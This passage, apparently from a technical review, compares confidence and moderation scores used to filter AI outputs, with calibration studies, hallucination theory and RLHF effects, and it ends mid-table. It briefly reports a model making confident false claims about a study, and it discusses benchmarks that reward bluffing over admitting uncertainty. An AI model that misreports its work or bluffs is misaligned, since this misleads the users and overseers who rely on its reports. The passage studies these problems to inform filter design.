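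Trained scores also depend on the kind of text in the training set. Kadavath and colleagues' head reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. When the task was to guess the last word of a passage, its AUROC was 0.61 after training on trivia alone and 0.85 after training on a mixture that included the task. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar decline with a simple probe on a model's final activations.

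### What commercial moderation scores mean

Many operators never see logits and instead send text to a vendor's moderation service, which returns a score for each category of harm. The score's meaning depends on the vendor, and sometimes on the specific product.

OpenAI describes the category scores of its moderation endpoint as the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the input contains content in that category. The scores do not measure severity. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and it advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than as an automatic decision to block. A score of 0 does not always mean the content is safe, because several categories, including hate and harassment, cover only text, and the service returns 0 in those categories for an image sent without text.

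It is less clear whether the scores can be read as probabilities. An earlier version of the documentation, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that they "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) then announced calibrated scores that more accurately represent the probability of a policy violation. A parallel announcement on OpenAI's forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, added that existing thresholds should work very similarly with future models. The current documentation is more cautious and says that policies based on the scores may need recalibration as the model changes.

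OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. AUPRC measures only how well the scores rank harmful content above harmless content. The document contains no calibration figures, so an operator who wants to treat the scores as probabilities has to check their calibration on labeled traffic.

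According to *Safety settings*, Google's documentation for the Gemini API, the adjustable filters rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and block content based only on that probability, not its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", but a reader might find the second sentence more severe.

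The version of the service for Google Cloud customers returns both scores. Google's *Safety and content filters* defines the probability score as how likely a response is to be associated with a harm and the severity score as how harmful it might be. The default method blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level. In Google's sample output, one response has a hate-speech probability of 0.11, rated negligible, and a severity of 0.28, rated low. At the strictest setting, the default method would block this response, but the probability-only method would let it through. The settings menu in the Google Cloud console uses only probability, so the same threshold can behave differently depending on whether the operator sets it in the console.

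For Gemini 2.5 and later models, both services leave the adjustable filters off by default. On Google Cloud, the service also returns no scores when the filters are off. A developer who wants scores without blocking needs a separate setting, which Google does not offer to everyone.

### Matching the score to the filter

The operator of a harm filter can use a label probability, a trained probe or a vendor's score. The choice depends mostly on what the operator can access and how closely the vendor's categories match the operator's policy. For a factuality filter, the choice depends on the errors the operator expects. Agreement among the model's answers suits errors that come from guessing. If the model is more likely to repeat falsehoods it has learned, every score that draws only on the model is weak, and the filter needs an outside source to check against.

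| Score | Access and cost | Can serve | Cannot serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities; no extra generation | Factuality filters for short answers in a fixed format | Factuality filters for free-form answers; harm filters |
| Renormalized label probability | Token probabilities; one pass of a guard model or classifier | Harm filters whose policy resembles the guard model's; factuality filters that choose among listed answers | Factuality filters for open-ended answers; harm filters that must rank by severity |
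| P(True) | Token probabilities; one extra pass for one token | Factuality filters for open-ended answers, after testing | Factuality filters aimed at errors that the model also accepts on review; harm filters |
| Stated confidence | Text only; a few extra tokens | Factuality filters that need a rough ranking and have no access to probabilities | Filters that need finely graded thresholds, or whose prompt or language differs from the tested one |
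| Agreement, including semantic entropy | Text only for the discrete variant; about ten extra answers plus entailment checks | Factuality filters aimed at arbitrary errors | Factuality filters aimed at repeated errors; harm filters |
| Trained head or probe | Usually weights or activations; labeled examples; cheap to run | Either filter, according to the labels, on traffic like the training data | Either filter on unfamiliar traffic; for P(IK), sorting right from wrong answers to one question |
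| Vendor moderation score | A call to the vendor's service | Harm filters for the vendor's listed categories | Factuality filters; harms outside the categories; ranking by severity, unless the vendor returns a severity score |

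## Testing how well a model judges its own answers

P(True), stated confidence and simply asking "is this correct?" are all ways to have a model grade its own answers. In most of these tests, right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, but the size of the gap and how well calibrated the scores are vary widely between tests.

### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with pretrained models, which had not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The largest had 52 billion parameters. The researchers first tested the models on answers that people had written. They took the correct option and one random wrong option from each multiple-choice question, showed each to the model separately, and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were near 0 or 1.

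The models then answered questions and judged their own answers. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, short computer programs and guessing the last word of a passage. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. For example, if a model gets 20% of its programs and 90% of its sums right, a P(True) of 50% overstates its accuracy on programs by 30 percentage points and understates it on sums by 40.

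Part of the reason is that models have trouble judging their own samples. A random wrong option for the first US president might be Michael Jackson, which is easy to reject. But a model asked for the third president is likely to sample "James Monroe" only if it gives that name a fairly high probability.

Two changes to the prompt helped. One was to include up to 20 example answers, each with the correct verdict. This improved the calibration of P(True) much more than its AUROC, roughly as relabelling did for Model C. The researchers drew the examples at random from the same test the model was taking, so a live filter can do the same only if someone has already labeled answers from its own traffic.

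The other change was to use the version of P(True) that first shows the model five of its own samples. In the presidential example, the list reads Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson, Washington, and the question is whether Monroe is right. The list gives the model other answers to compare with Monroe, and the repetition of Jefferson is itself a hint. The method therefore resembles the agreement scores, except that the model evaluates the samples instead of a program counting them. Combining the worked examples with the samples gave the best Brier score in every case.

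Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. They warned against comparing Brier scores across model sizes on programming, because the small models' programs were nearly all wrong and a model could get a good score by rejecting everything.

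### Good ranking with poor calibration

Newer models rank their answers well without any worked examples. Xie and colleagues tested their yes-or-no version of P(True) on five open models. On school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on trivia without source passages (TriviaQA), they measured:

| Model | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUROC | Maths: ECE | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: AUROC | Trivia: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
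| Qwen3 4B | 92.5% | 0.773 | 0.069 | 54.2% | 0.829 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3 30B | 96.4% | 0.787 | 0.026 | 73.0% | 0.859 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86.1% | 0.686 | 0.121 | 53.4% | 0.775 | 0.411 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.9% | 0.801 | 0.045 | 72.0% | 0.814 | 0.231 |
| GLM-4 9B | 65.4% | 0.734 | 0.137 | 60.5% | 0.748 | 0.315 |

Qwen3 4B's scores for its own trivia answers have an AUROC of 0.829, which means a right answer scores higher than a wrong one about five times in six. The best argument for self-evaluation is that it gives this much information for very little compute, and nothing in the later studies overturns that argument.

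The calibration figures look mixed, and the good ones are less impressive than they seem. A model that gave 100% confidence for every answer would have an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to its error rate. For Qwen3 30B on mathematics, that would be 0.036. Its actual ECE was 0.026, which is low mostly because the model was rarely wrong. On trivia, where the models made many more mistakes, Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.411, not far below the 0.466 it would have had with 100% confidence for every answer.

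The form of the miscalibration has also changed since 2022, when scores bunched near 0.5. Xie and colleagues found scores that stay near 0 where accuracy is low and jump to almost 1 once accuracy passes a certain level. They attribute this to reinforcement learning at the end of training. Most of the range between 0 and 1 goes unused, so an operator who moves a threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 may see very little change.

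How much a mistaken confidence score matters depends on what the score is used to decide. Xie and colleagues used confidence to decide when a model should look up source material for a trivia question. With 58% of the lookups, they achieved 95% of the accuracy gain possible from looking up everything. In that setting, a mistaken score leads to one needless search or one missed correction. A filter that releases answers with no other check relies much more heavily on the score.

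### When a second look is worth the cost

Even an informative score may add little to the probabilities the model has already computed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on five small open models, using only multiple-choice questions. These included difficult science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions.

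Phalod chose each model's answer by scoring the options, so the models did not write out their answers. He averaged the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and used a softmax to turn the averages into probabilities. The option with the highest probability was the model's answer, and that probability was the baseline confidence. He compared it with P(True) for the same answer, which he calls self-verification. He tried two wordings of the true-or-false question, and the table shows the results for the one that framed the task as an audit. Each cell gives the baseline first and self-verification second.

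| Model | ARC: AUROC | ARC: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 → 0.755 | 0.134 → 0.080 | 0.590 → 0.624 | 0.109 → 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 → 0.770 | 0.119 → 0.275 | 0.611 → 0.620 | 0.075 → 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 → 0.879 | 0.166 → 0.252 | 0.593 → 0.665 | 0.123 → 0.361 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 → 0.525 | 0.080 → 0.502 | 0.562 → 0.372 | 0.040 → 0.532 |
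| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 → 0.489 | 0.383 → 0.320 | 0.614 → 0.524 | 0.399 → 0.348 |

On the science questions, self-verification greatly improved ranking for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. Calibration improved for Phi-2 but got worse for both Qwen models, including the larger one, which had the best ranking of all. A buyer looking only at ECE would therefore have rejected the larger Qwen model's self-verification score, the most useful score in the table.

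TinyLlama's baseline, by contrast, had a low ECE on the science questions (0.080), but its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. It answered 28% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing among four options. In this it resembles Model A, whose one fixed score matched its accuracy. On TruthfulQA, self-verification lowered TinyLlama's AUROC to well below 0.5, so its wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones. A filter using that score would do worse than one that withheld answers at random.

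Phalod suggests that a model may detect when its reasoning was weak but not when a fluent answer is false, which would explain why the method did worse on misconceptions. He presents this only as an interpretation, since the two tests differ in several other ways.

Much of the advantage disappears against a better baseline. Adding up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, instead of averaging them, needs no second pass. Suppose that a system may answer only as long as at most 10% of the answers it gives are wrong. With Qwen2.5 7B and Phalod's default wording, it could answer the following shares of questions:

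| Score | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Self-verification | 46.3% | 0.3% |
| Summed log-probability | 33.4% | 11.8% |

Self-verification performs best on the science questions but is useless on the questions about misconceptions. The summed score is also used to select its own answers, so some of its advantage may come from better answers rather than better confidence estimates.

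Phalod concludes that the method helps some models on tasks like ARC, mainly in comparison with the averaged score, and that nobody should adopt it without testing it on the task at hand. The evidence supports the warning more firmly than the claim that the method helps. He works alone and tested two prompts on models of at most 8 billion parameters. The DeepSeek model, which its developers trained to reason in writing, had no space to do so and got only 28% of the science questions right. Its poor result is weak evidence of how reasoning models judge their answers in normal use.

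### Hard questions and easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested larger models and used their stated confidence. They registered their plan in advance and gave six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and six were ordinary chat models. For five of the six sets, the prompt told the models to think step by step. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time.

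That gap of nine points depends heavily on the questions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%. All but the smallest model tended to be underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions, which were easy for them. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

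The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared each stated chance with the actual chance from US Social Security life tables. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the actual chance was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual chance was 92.0%.

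The reasoning models did far better on this test. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Their average expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.037 and 0.150, respectively, although both groups guessed about equally well. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case, stating 79.8% confidence on average when its actual chance of being right was 53.0%. Its overconfidence rose by almost ten points for every ten-point increase in difficulty, as it would if its stated confidence did not depend on difficulty.

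Applying the 0.94 to a factuality filter would be a mistake. In LifeEval, the uncertainty is about how long people live, and a model can calculate it from what it knows about mortality. When a model names the wrong drug target, the uncertainty is in its own knowledge, and it has no table to calculate that from. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the test is idiosyncratic. The reasoning models also differ from the chat models in size and age, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

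To keep the comparison even, the researchers used only questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which cut the law school set from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe". This removed some of the cases in which a model did express doubt, though it is defensible when the aim is to measure numbers.

The hard–easy effect should worry an operator most. A threshold that looks safe on an easy test will let through too many errors on hard questions, which are often the reason for installing the filter. Rounding is a smaller problem. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' confidence figures were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models, so thresholds of 91 and 94 would treat nearly all of a chat model's answers the same way.

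### Frontier models searching documents

Filters increasingly judge answers that a model has put together from files. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested the flagship models of six companies on this kind of work. He created a folder of fictional finance and insurance documents and wrote 41 questions, each designed to require linking two to five facts. The models could search and read the files with ordinary command-line tools, and had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a list of the files they had used.

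The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the clean condition and all the documents in the buried condition. Each model answered the questions three times, giving 123 answers per condition.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its clean answers a confidence between 90 and 100, averaging 98.5, but only 82.9% of them were right. A confidence threshold of 90 or lower would have stopped none of its 21 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated. It rated 97 answers in the same range, averaging 94.5, and 94.8% of those were right. Its lower scores matched its accuracy less closely. Only 13 of the 20 answers it rated between 80 and 89 were right, but 20 answers to partly repeated questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

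Sánchez also gave most of the models an easier quiz that required reading values from pictures of charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence on the quiz was 97.9, close to its accuracy of 97.1%. Its confidence was almost the same on the folder task, where its accuracy was 14 points lower. Fable 5 also got 97.1% of the quiz right but stated an average confidence of 89.3, so it was underconfident. Someone who tested only on the quiz would have preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, which would have been the wrong choice for the harder task.

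The buried condition shows how these differences would affect a filter whose operator sends every answer with a confidence below 90 to a reviewer. The counts below are calculated from the figures Sánchez reports for each confidence range. They exclude 14 wrong answers without a usable confidence number.

| Model | Average confidence, answers at 90 or above | Share of those right | Wrong answers sent to review | Right answers sent to review |
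|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.4 | 81.4% | 4 of 26 | 1 of 97 |
| Fable 5 | 93.5 | 88.9% | 14 of 23 | 23 of 95 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.1 | 91.8% | 16 of 23 | 21 of 99 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 94.0 | 93.4% | 27 of 32 | 20 of 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0 | 79.6% | 10 of 31 | 1 of 83 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 97.4 | 78.2% | 10 of 32 | 12 of 91 |

The same rule would catch 84% of Qwen3.8-Max's errors but only 15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though the two models were about equally accurate, at 74% and 79%. An operator can therefore infer little from a model's accuracy about whether its confidence can support a filter. The rule would also send more than a fifth of Qwen3.8-Max's right answers to review. A threshold higher than 90 might suit GPT-5.6 Sol better, but the published ranges are too coarse to check this.

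Across the six models, 167 wrong answers came with a usable confidence number, and 120 of them (72%) had a stated confidence of 80 or above. That share depends on how the answers are graded. The original grader was a program that looked for an expected phrase or number, and it rejected some correct answers for their form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". When Sánchez had an automated system review the grades, fewer answers counted as wrong, and the share of those with high confidence fell to about 50%.

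The revised grading also has problems. Sánchez reviewed a sample of answers without knowing which model had written them. In that sample, he overruled 4 of the 34 verdicts that the automated system had changed from wrong to right. He treats the 50% figure as provisional and asks that nobody quote either figure without saying how the answers were graded. Marking right answers as wrong also makes the models look more overconfident than they were. A stricter correction that accepted only equivalent spellings, dates and names turned 46 wrong answers into right ones, or about four per model and condition if they were evenly spread. At that rate, GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence would shrink by about three points but not disappear.

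The study has other limits. It used 41 questions, two of which turned out to be defective, and three runs of the same question are not three independent tests. The table has so few wrong answers that a different set of questions could change the order of the models, and Sánchez declines to rank them. The instructions also gave the models no option to decline a question. Sánchez, the only author, works at a company called Toryx and plans to test a system for linking answers to their sources next. His conclusion that operators should check evidence instead of trusting confidence fits that plan. It may well be right, but someone without a stake in it should repeat the measurement on more questions.

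Sánchez also reports that Fable 5, while helping him write the paper, produced accurate tables of results but in the same session made three false claims about how the study worked, in the same confident tone. One incident is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it points to a weakness of giving a long reply a single score, which cannot show which sentences are false.

### Asking whether a reply is safe

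A harm filter can also use self-evaluation, in which the chatbot judges whether its own reply is safe. Unless the prompt spells out a policy, the chatbot relies on whatever idea of safety it learned in training. A risk specific to harm filters is that a user's message that led the chatbot to write a harmful reply may also influence its verdict on that reply, if the message is still in the prompt.

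In *SafeConf*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how well two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, judge the safety of their own answers, and then tried to improve those judgments. Before any extra training, Qwen judged its answers to SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, with 64.8% accuracy, and Llama with 56.4%. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their stated confidence was 0.227 for Qwen and 0.293 for Llama. On open-ended tests, accuracy was between 73% and 89% and ECE was lower. More elaborate prompts did not reliably help. Having Qwen audit its replies for harmful content raised its accuracy on one open-ended test from 88.4% to 91.2%, but lowered it on SafetyBench from 64.8% to 58.9%.

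To build training data, the researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each safety question in several ways and answer all the versions. The share of versions it answered correctly became the confidence score for the original question. They then fine-tuned the two open models on questions, answers, verdicts and scores. ECE on SafetyBench fell to 0.051 for Qwen and 0.209 for Llama, and accuracy rose on every test. Training on the safety verdicts without the confidence scores produced about two thirds of Qwen's improvement on SafetyBench.

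These accuracies look different next to how often the models' replies were safe to begin with. Zhang and colleagues report the share of unsafe replies separately. If the models judged those same replies, as the description of the method suggests, a rule that called every reply safe would have scored as follows:

| Model and test | Self-evaluation, before training | Always "safe", before | Self-evaluation, after training | Always "safe", after |
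|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, SafetyBench | 64.8% | 83.6% | 82.3% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, S-eval | 84.1% | 82.3% | 84.7% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, JADE | 88.4% | 86.8% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SafetyBench | 56.4% | 73.2% | 64.5% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, S-eval | 73.5% | 71.8% | 86.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAN | 89.3% | 88.1% | 91.9% | 90.3% |

Llama was the only model that clearly beat the rule, and it did so only on S-eval after training. Before training, Qwen's accuracy on SafetyBench was so far below the rule's that it must have called at least 22% of its safe answers unsafe, even if it missed every unsafe one. Its verdicts could still be useful, because a filter that catches harm can have lower accuracy than one that catches nothing, as Finley's tornado forecasts showed. But accuracy is not enough to establish that they are useful, and the main results do not include recall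 on unsafe replies.

The training also changed what the confidence score means, because the instructions tie high confidence to safe replies and low confidence to unsafe ones. A score of 0.1 could mean either that the reply is very probably unsafe or that the model is unsure of its verdict, which makes the fall in ECE hard to interpret. The researchers also left out examples in which GPT-4o mini got the original question right but most of the rewritten versions wrong, or the reverse. Those examples would have taught a model what an uncertain case looks like.

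The word "self" can mislead here too, because the training scores record how consistently GPT-4o mini answered, not how consistently the models being trained did. GPT-4o mini also supplied the reference verdicts for the open-ended tests. Its safety labels agreed closely with those of three human annotators, which supports their reliability. But a model trained on these scores learns which questions are difficult for GPT-4o mini, and may learn nothing about its own mistakes.

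The paper reports that training reduced Qwen's share of unsafe answers on SafetyBench by 1.65 percentage points, but its table shows a rise from 16.4% to 18.1%. The share fell in the other five comparisons.

An operator who wants a chatbot to check its own replies for harm should compare it with a guard model that reads the same replies under the same written policy. If the chatbot does not catch more unsafe replies at the same false positive rate, the reason to use it is to avoid running a second model.

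## Finding why confidence departs from accuracy

Two models can have the same gap between confidence and accuracy for different reasons, and the fix depends on the reason. For example, comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question can expose a guess, but not a myth the model has learned. A model can pick up such faults at several stages of training, and each shows up differently in tests.

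### What next-token training rewards

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training reduces the average negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained as a chatbot.

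This loss penalizes miscalibration. Suppose a base model answers a group of questions with two possible answers each, always assigns its preferred answer a probability of 0.7, and is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is $-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) = 0.696$. Lowering every 0.7 to 0.6 would cut the loss to 0.673 without the model learning any new facts. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce this loss, so it should find such an easy improvement.

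In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this reasoning from single tokens to whole answers. They proved that a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. They also expect, though this is partly conjecture, that pretraining will find the adjustment if the model can tell, before writing the first word, how its answers would divide among the possible meanings.

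To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such tests on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered straight away.

The pattern did not hold when models reasoned step by step on mathematics, where a model usually can't predict its answer before working it out. On school problems, the base models became underconfident. The most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of them.

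### Why a calibrated model still makes false statements

Suppose the training data never mention a person's birthday. The best a calibrated base model can do is assign each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Any date it outputs is then almost certainly wrong, even though its confidence is accurate.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) worked out how often such models must hallucinate about arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. Their argument uses an estimate, dating back to Alan Turing, that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once.

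If 20% of the factual statements in the training data occur only once, then about 20% of the facts in fresh text will be ones the training data never contained. A model that matches the statistics of fresh text must therefore devote about 20% of its factual statements to things it has never seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and far more of the possible statements are false than true, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. For $n$ training documents, their simplest bound is

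$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \cdot |\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and it holds for at least 99% of the training sets one might draw.

The bound assumes a simplified setting in which each document contains at most one fact, the training data contain no falsehoods, nobody prompts the model, and the unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala expect real conditions to be worse. They also say that the bound does not explain invented references or arithmetic errors, because titles of books and articles usually appear many times in training data and arithmetic follows rules. Invented references must have some other cause, such as limited capacity.

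Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalized the result by connecting writing to classification. Take the set $V$ of valid statements and the set $E$ of plausible errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution $p$ and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Then use the base model $\hat{p}$ as a classifier that calls a statement valid if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of errors in the model's own writing satisfies

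$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often statements above the $1/|E|$ threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training distribution.

The classifier uses a probability threshold of $1/|E|$ and makes two kinds of mistake, one on each half of the test. First, it accepts errors above the threshold. Because the model gives each of these a probability of more than $1/|E|$, their share of all errors is no larger than the chance that the model writes one of them. Second, it rejects valid statements below the threshold. Statements below the threshold are as common in the model's output as in the training distribution, to within $\delta$. The valid ones make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and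 the other statements below the threshold are errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

The unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. There is one valid date and 364 errors. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 puts none above the 1/364 threshold, so it rejects them all, including the true date, which makes up half the test. Here $\delta$ is zero, so the bound is $1 - 1/364 = 0.99725$, and the actual error rate is $364/365 = 0.99726$.

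For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the earlier result that allows for prompts and for the reply "I don't know". The error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, minus some corrections. For birthdays, with 100 million training examples and a 20% share, the corrections other than $\delta$ total about 2 percentage points, so the bound is about 18% before subtracting $\delta$. With a million examples and the same share, they total about 12 points, and the bound falls to about 8%.

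The inequality assumes error-free training data, but it holds for any architecture. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it predicts text very poorly, which makes $\delta$ large. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers plus a calculator, with "I don't know" for everything else, would not hallucinate either.

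A factuality filter is most likely to catch errors of this kind, because they come with low confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A filter that compared the answers would have caught the problem, although each answer looked like a plain fact on its own. To test whether missing facts are the cause, an operator can sort questions by how rarely the relevant fact is likely to appear in print. If they are the cause, accuracy will fall as the facts get rarer, and confidence should fall with it.

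Harmful text needs a different explanation because the assumption of error-free training data does not hold for it. Web text includes threats and instructions for attacks, so a base model can learn to write them by imitation.

### What preference training changes

To turn a base model into a chatbot, developers usually train it further on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. This training no longer aims to minimize the next-token loss, which was the reason to expect the model to be calibrated.

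Suppose a base model divides its probability between Jefferson and Monroe at 0.7 and 0.3, and that on questions like this the first answer is right 70% of the time and the second 30%. The next-token loss is lowest when the model keeps this split. If the model is then trained with a reward of 1 for each right answer, saying "Jefferson" with probability $p$ gives an average reward of $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The model would then always say "Jefferson" and assign it probability 1.0, although such answers are right only 70% of the time. A question with a split of 0.55 to 0.45 would also end up at 1.0, so the score would no longer be calibrated or distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones. Real training stops short of this extreme but pushes probabilities toward it.

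The best-known evidence is two plots in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so after it. Kalai and Vempala reprint the plots as consistent with their theory that a model can hallucinate less only by becoming less calibrated. They concede that a multiple-choice test measures something different from the calibration in their theorem, so the plots support the theory only loosely.

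Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found a similar decline in the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's token probabilities after RLHF. They then tested whether the model's stated confidence was better calibrated. For each question, they drew ten answers and estimated the model's probability as the share that agreed with the most common answer. They compared this estimate with a percentage the model wrote next to its answer. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of both measures on trivia (TriviaQA) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

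| Model | Trivia: sampled | Trivia: stated | Misconceptions: sampled | Misconceptions: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

On trivia, the stated figure was better calibrated than the token probabilities for all five models. These models are now outdated, and later tests by Sánchez and by Michael and colleagues found large overconfidence in the stated figures of several newer models. The comparison still matters because training can make a model's token probabilities useless while the numbers it writes remain informative, or the other way round.

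More recent work on open models mostly agrees with the older findings. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many chat models were overconfident on questions where base models were calibrated. They also compared three models based on Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained only to imitate example replies were better calibrated than the third, which had also gone through direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. That third model was significantly miscalibrated. The theory predicts this, since imitation uses the same loss as pretraining, although one lineage is a small sample. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was phrased.

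There is much less public evidence about the newest closed models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves, but its source is the GPT-4 report. Developers have changed their training a great deal since then, and some now reward calibrated confidence directly. The reasoning models in Michael and colleagues' work were trained with plenty of reinforcement learning and gave well-calibrated figures for human lifespans. GPT-4's overconfidence therefore doesn't show that every current chatbot is overconfident.

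The same paper cites work from 2026 that found chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Base models usually have no explicit way to tell the two apart, but the chat format provides one, apparently with bad results. An operator who uses P(True) can check for this by putting the same answer in the user's message and comparing the scores.

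If the weights of both the base and chat models are public, an operator can test whether preference training damaged calibration by running both models on the same questions. If only the chat model falls below the diagonal of the reliability diagram, the problem arose after pretraining. With a closed model, the operator can only look for the symptom, a cluster of scores near 1 that includes many wrong answers, which can also have other causes.

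### Grading that pays for guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots also keep bluffing because the tests developers use to compare models reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with a chance $q$ of being right therefore earns $q$ points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns, however small $q$ is. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a reply with invented details.

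Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. Answering is then worth

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive exactly when $q > t$. At $t = 0.9$ a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering, one that is 80% sure loses a full point, and one that is exactly 90% sure breaks even.

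Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The second guesses on those 40 and gets a quarter of them right, so it finishes with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

| Target $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
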